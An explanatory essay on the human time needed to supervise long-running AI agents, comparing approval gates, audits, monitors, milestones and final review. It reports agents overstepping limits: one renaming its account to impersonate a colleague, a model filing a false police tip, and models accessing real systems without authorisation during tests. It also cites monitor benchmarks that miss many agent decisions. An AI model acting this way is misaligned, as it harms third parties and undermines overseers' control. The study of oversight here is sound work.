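In this model, routine requests make the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous action, even if each request is reasonable. Suppose the agent takes 50 harmless actions before a dangerous one, and the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests. If the agent asks about 88% of the harmless actions, the reviewer has handled 44 requests before the dangerous action and misses it 38% of the time. If the agent asks about only 26%, the reviewer has handled 13 and is still fresh.

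Supervising an agent for months may also wear down the skills that supervision requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) bases this argument on decades of research on automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that operators of automated systems get less practice as the systems do more, and so are least prepared when they have to take over. An engineer who spends a year approving an agent's code writes much less code during that time. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue, and making sure they keep practising the work. It doesn't test these measures, and each one adds human hours that a count of approvals leaves out.

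### A biology laboratory that checks its agents

Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They wanted to see what supervision requires beyond approving commands. The laboratory's scientists test whether agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks acceptably. Passi and Singh distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it live and steering it beforehand.

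In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. The agent's final numbers were within the permitted error, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the scientists audited the procedure, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

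Such an audit requires reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If a group of agents wrote that much every hour for five days, a person would need 60 hours to read it all, the same time it would take to approve 43,200 actions.

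Monitoring can be much quicker if an expert knows what to look for. Another task was to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. One of the scientists plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the scientist can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

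But the plot can look right when the labels are wrong. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data from one to the other without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the lines in the plot still alternate.

Steering an agent through detailed instructions moves the human effort to the start of the task. The scientists debated how much of the method to include in the instructions. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions. The detailed version listed intermediate steps and file conventions and supplied ready-made functions. Writing instructions like these means doing part of the job. The scientists also worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into their test. A client who just wants the job done won't mind that, but still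 has to spend time writing the instructions.

Passi and Singh's cases are most useful as examples of mistakes that each kind of supervision can miss. Auditing finds the single fly, but only after the run. A plot reveals only the errors that change its shape, and instructions can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Passi and Singh didn't measure how long any of this took, and the laboratory was testing agents on small tasks, not relying on them for week-long projects.

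### Stopping only before consequential actions

An agent can read files, make plans and test code without affecting anybody, so a supervisor could ignore those actions and approve only the ones that change something outside the agent's workspace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how much attention this can save. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Alex, then sent its question to a different colleague and waited, but got no answer.

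In 22 minutes, the agent took 98 actions. Only two, the new account name and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and these were the mistakes that ruined the run. A supervisor who approved only actions of this kind would have reviewed both mistakes while making two judgments instead of 98.

The agent then spent 81 turns waiting, which the supervisor would not have seen because waiting changes nothing. On a run of several days, an agent could wait like this for a whole weekend. A simple alarm for lack of progress would help.

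According to Anthropic's February study, about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. If the same share applied to the five-day run, the supervisor would have to approve about 346 actions instead of 43,200. At two minutes each, enough to read an e-mail and check who will receive it, this would take about 11 and a half hours. The time would still grow in proportion to the length of the run, but much more slowly than if the supervisor approved every action. An agent that deals with customers all day could require much more time.

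Deciding which actions are consequential takes care. Uploading code to a team's private storage is routine, but sending it to a public site is a leak, so Anthropic's automatic check now looks up whether the destination is public before it allows the upload. In one long session at the company, the check blocked commands that would have shut down about two thousand groups of running programs and interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors.

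Telling the agent to stop before such actions isn't enough, because the agent has to remember the instruction. A permission system it can't skip is safer. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first.

Many serious mistakes don't begin with a consequential action. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the complete records of 95 failed runs and find where each failure began. The typical fault was a wrong decision or an invented fact about the task. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. If these proportions held for a five-day run, the fault would occur near the end of the first day and become visible more than three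 days later. The runs in the study were far shorter, often only ten to thirty steps, so the proportions may be quite different on long projects.

By the time the agent asks to do something irreversible, its plan may have been wrong for days, yet the request can look reasonable. The supervisor of the booking project might check the wording and recipients of an e-mail telling 2,000 patients that online booking is open, then approve it because nothing in the request shows the missing time zone.

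### Letting the agent ask

The agent can also decide when it needs a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), collect test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) and obtain a password or other access (12%).

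The number of questions an agent asks depends on how many decisions it is unsure about, which may grow more slowly than the number of actions it takes. Once a client has explained how the clinic handles cancellations, the agent can apply the answer everywhere. In Anthropic's data from its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with agents needing to ask less, but both models and users changed over those months, so we can't attribute the improvement to better questions.

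Answering a question takes the client little time, but waiting for the answer can hold up the work. If the agent asks something at six in the evening and the client answers at nine the next morning, the agent loses 15 of its 120 hours, unless it can work on another part in the meantime.

An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for clarification. The one that renamed its account believed it had already asked Alex, so it saw nothing to clarify. This seems to be common. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. People interrupt agents to fix such mistakes. In Anthropic's study, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked.

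### Reading a summary with evidence attached

A person who doesn't have time to read the log can read the agent's own summary, but it may leave out the decision that the person would have questioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a second model, the monitor, can find such decisions and point to the evidence for them. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. In the first, the researchers deleted some requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to identify what the software did that the description didn't specify. In the second, they changed five behaviours in a program without making any existing test fail. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept similar ones.

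The third part comes closest to supervising a real agent. It uses programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided by itself. The monitor saw only the record up to that point and had to find the decision. Sun and colleagues compared monitors that read the raw record with monitors that read a version organised by a fixed program, which grouped each request with the actions that followed and kept links to the original text. They counted how often the monitor cited at least one of the relevant passages:

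| Monitor | Raw record | Organised record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% |

The organised record helped all four monitors, but even the best ones cited none of the relevant passages in 39 of the 100 sessions. Newer models would probably do better, but a supervisor who reads only the monitor's list cannot tell what is missing from it.

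Longer records were harder for the models. With the raw record, the average for three of them fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third. Organising the record raised the average for the longest third by 11 percentage points. The sessions in that third typically had about 86,000 tokens. Even at 100 tokens per action, the record of the five-day run would be 50 times as long.

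Sun and colleagues also added this kind of review to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for five research tasks. In one, data reserved for testing had slipped into the training data and made a new method look better than it was. In another, a check of an outside service had passed only because the program reused an old response. Codex reported these problems to the user only when the review was added. The researchers selected these examples and didn't measure a success rate. They also didn't time any people, so how much time linked evidence saves a supervisor is still unknown.

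### Setting milestones

A supervisor can also agree with the agent to review the work together at a few points, starting with the plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans may contain more to disagree with. But people also seem to read them properly, perhaps because a plan is about what they want, while a command is about how the agent will do it.

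An early milestone is valuable if faults arise early. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of 95 cases. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again. For the five-day run, reviewing the plan on the first morning and the first working version that evening would probably prevent more wasted work than two reviews on the last day.

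Milestone reviews don't cover what happens between them, and a review on Wednesday can't undo an e-mail sent to patients on Tuesday. Work can also pass a milestone for the wrong reasons. The agent that used one fly for the whole group would have passed a milestone that checked only its numbers. The reviewer needs at least one test that the agent didn't choose, such as repeating the analysis with a different set of flies or booking an appointment for July.

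If an agent's work is reviewed at daily milestones, a longer run needs more reviews. Each review may also take longer, because a reviewer on day ten has more earlier work to remember than one on day two.

### What it costs to find out late

If nobody looks at an action when the agent takes it, people may find out much later or not at all. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, as reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

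The direct damage was small because the tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. A more credible-looking tip could have taken up detectives' time for all 81 days, and a single approval step before the model submitted the form would have prevented it.

Reading a random sample of logs would hardly have helped. Suppose the agent submits a form it shouldn't in one run out of a thousand, and a supervisor reads 5% of all logs. On average, the agent will complete 20,000 runs before the supervisor reads a log that shows this mistake. A program that lists every form sent to an outside website would give the supervisor far less to read and could reveal the problem the day it happens.

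When a problem is discovered late, someone also has to search through old records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records after learning in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). At one minute per record, a person would need more than 2,350 hours. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the earliest incident dated from April and that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything.

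When a project keeps building on its own earlier work, mistakes also become harder to fix the longer they go unnoticed. If the booking agent stores appointments without a time zone on Monday, an engineer who notices that evening only has to change one file. By Friday, the reminders, the calendar and the weekly reports may all rely on the wrong format, and the engineer also has to find out which patients received the wrong time.

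### Human time on the longest runs

Companies already let agents work through the night. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, research agents try to improve the scores of its systems overnight and by morning deliver finished code changes for engineers to review. At Adobe, agents build and check the pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. In both cases, people have moved their effort from the run itself to specifying the work beforehand and reviewing it afterward. Anthropic's descriptions of these projects don't include the hours engineers spend on either task.

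The 10-to-30-hour research runs by Fu and colleagues are among the longest for which researchers have described what people did during the run. Systematic measurements of human time on runs lasting several days or weeks seem to be scarce. For *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,419 papers on long tasks for agents in a first systematic search. Only ten were mainly about why long runs fail or how to oversee them, so the team ran a second search for such work.

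Without measurements, we can at least estimate which parts of the job would take the most time. The following invented budget for the five-day run combines several of the methods above:

| Human work | Amount | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification and reviewing the plan | Once | 8 hours |
| Approving irreversible actions | 346 at 2 minutes | 11.5 hours |
| Answering the agent's questions | 20 at 10 minutes | 3.3 hours |
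| Reviewing milestones | 4 at 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Reviewing the finished work | 27% of the time a person would need to do it | 11 hours for 40 hours of work, 259 hours for 960 |

The first four rows add up to about 27 hours, less than half the time needed to approve every action. The last row, the final review, depends on how much work the agent does. If the agent does a person's working week of work in five days, the final review takes about 11 hours, using the ratio from GDPval. But the agent that built the clinic's first booking system did 24 hours' worth of work in three hours. At that speed, a five-day run produces 960 hours' worth of work, about six months full-time for one person, and reviewing it takes more than six weeks.

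Current agents can't reliably complete a single task that long, since METR's time horizon is about a working week. A run that produces so much will mostly consist of smaller pieces, some of which programs can test. Still, judging by the budget, the main problem may be reviewing the agent's finished work rather than supervising it while it works. A company can cut approvals by a factor of 100 and then find that its engineers spend all their time on review.
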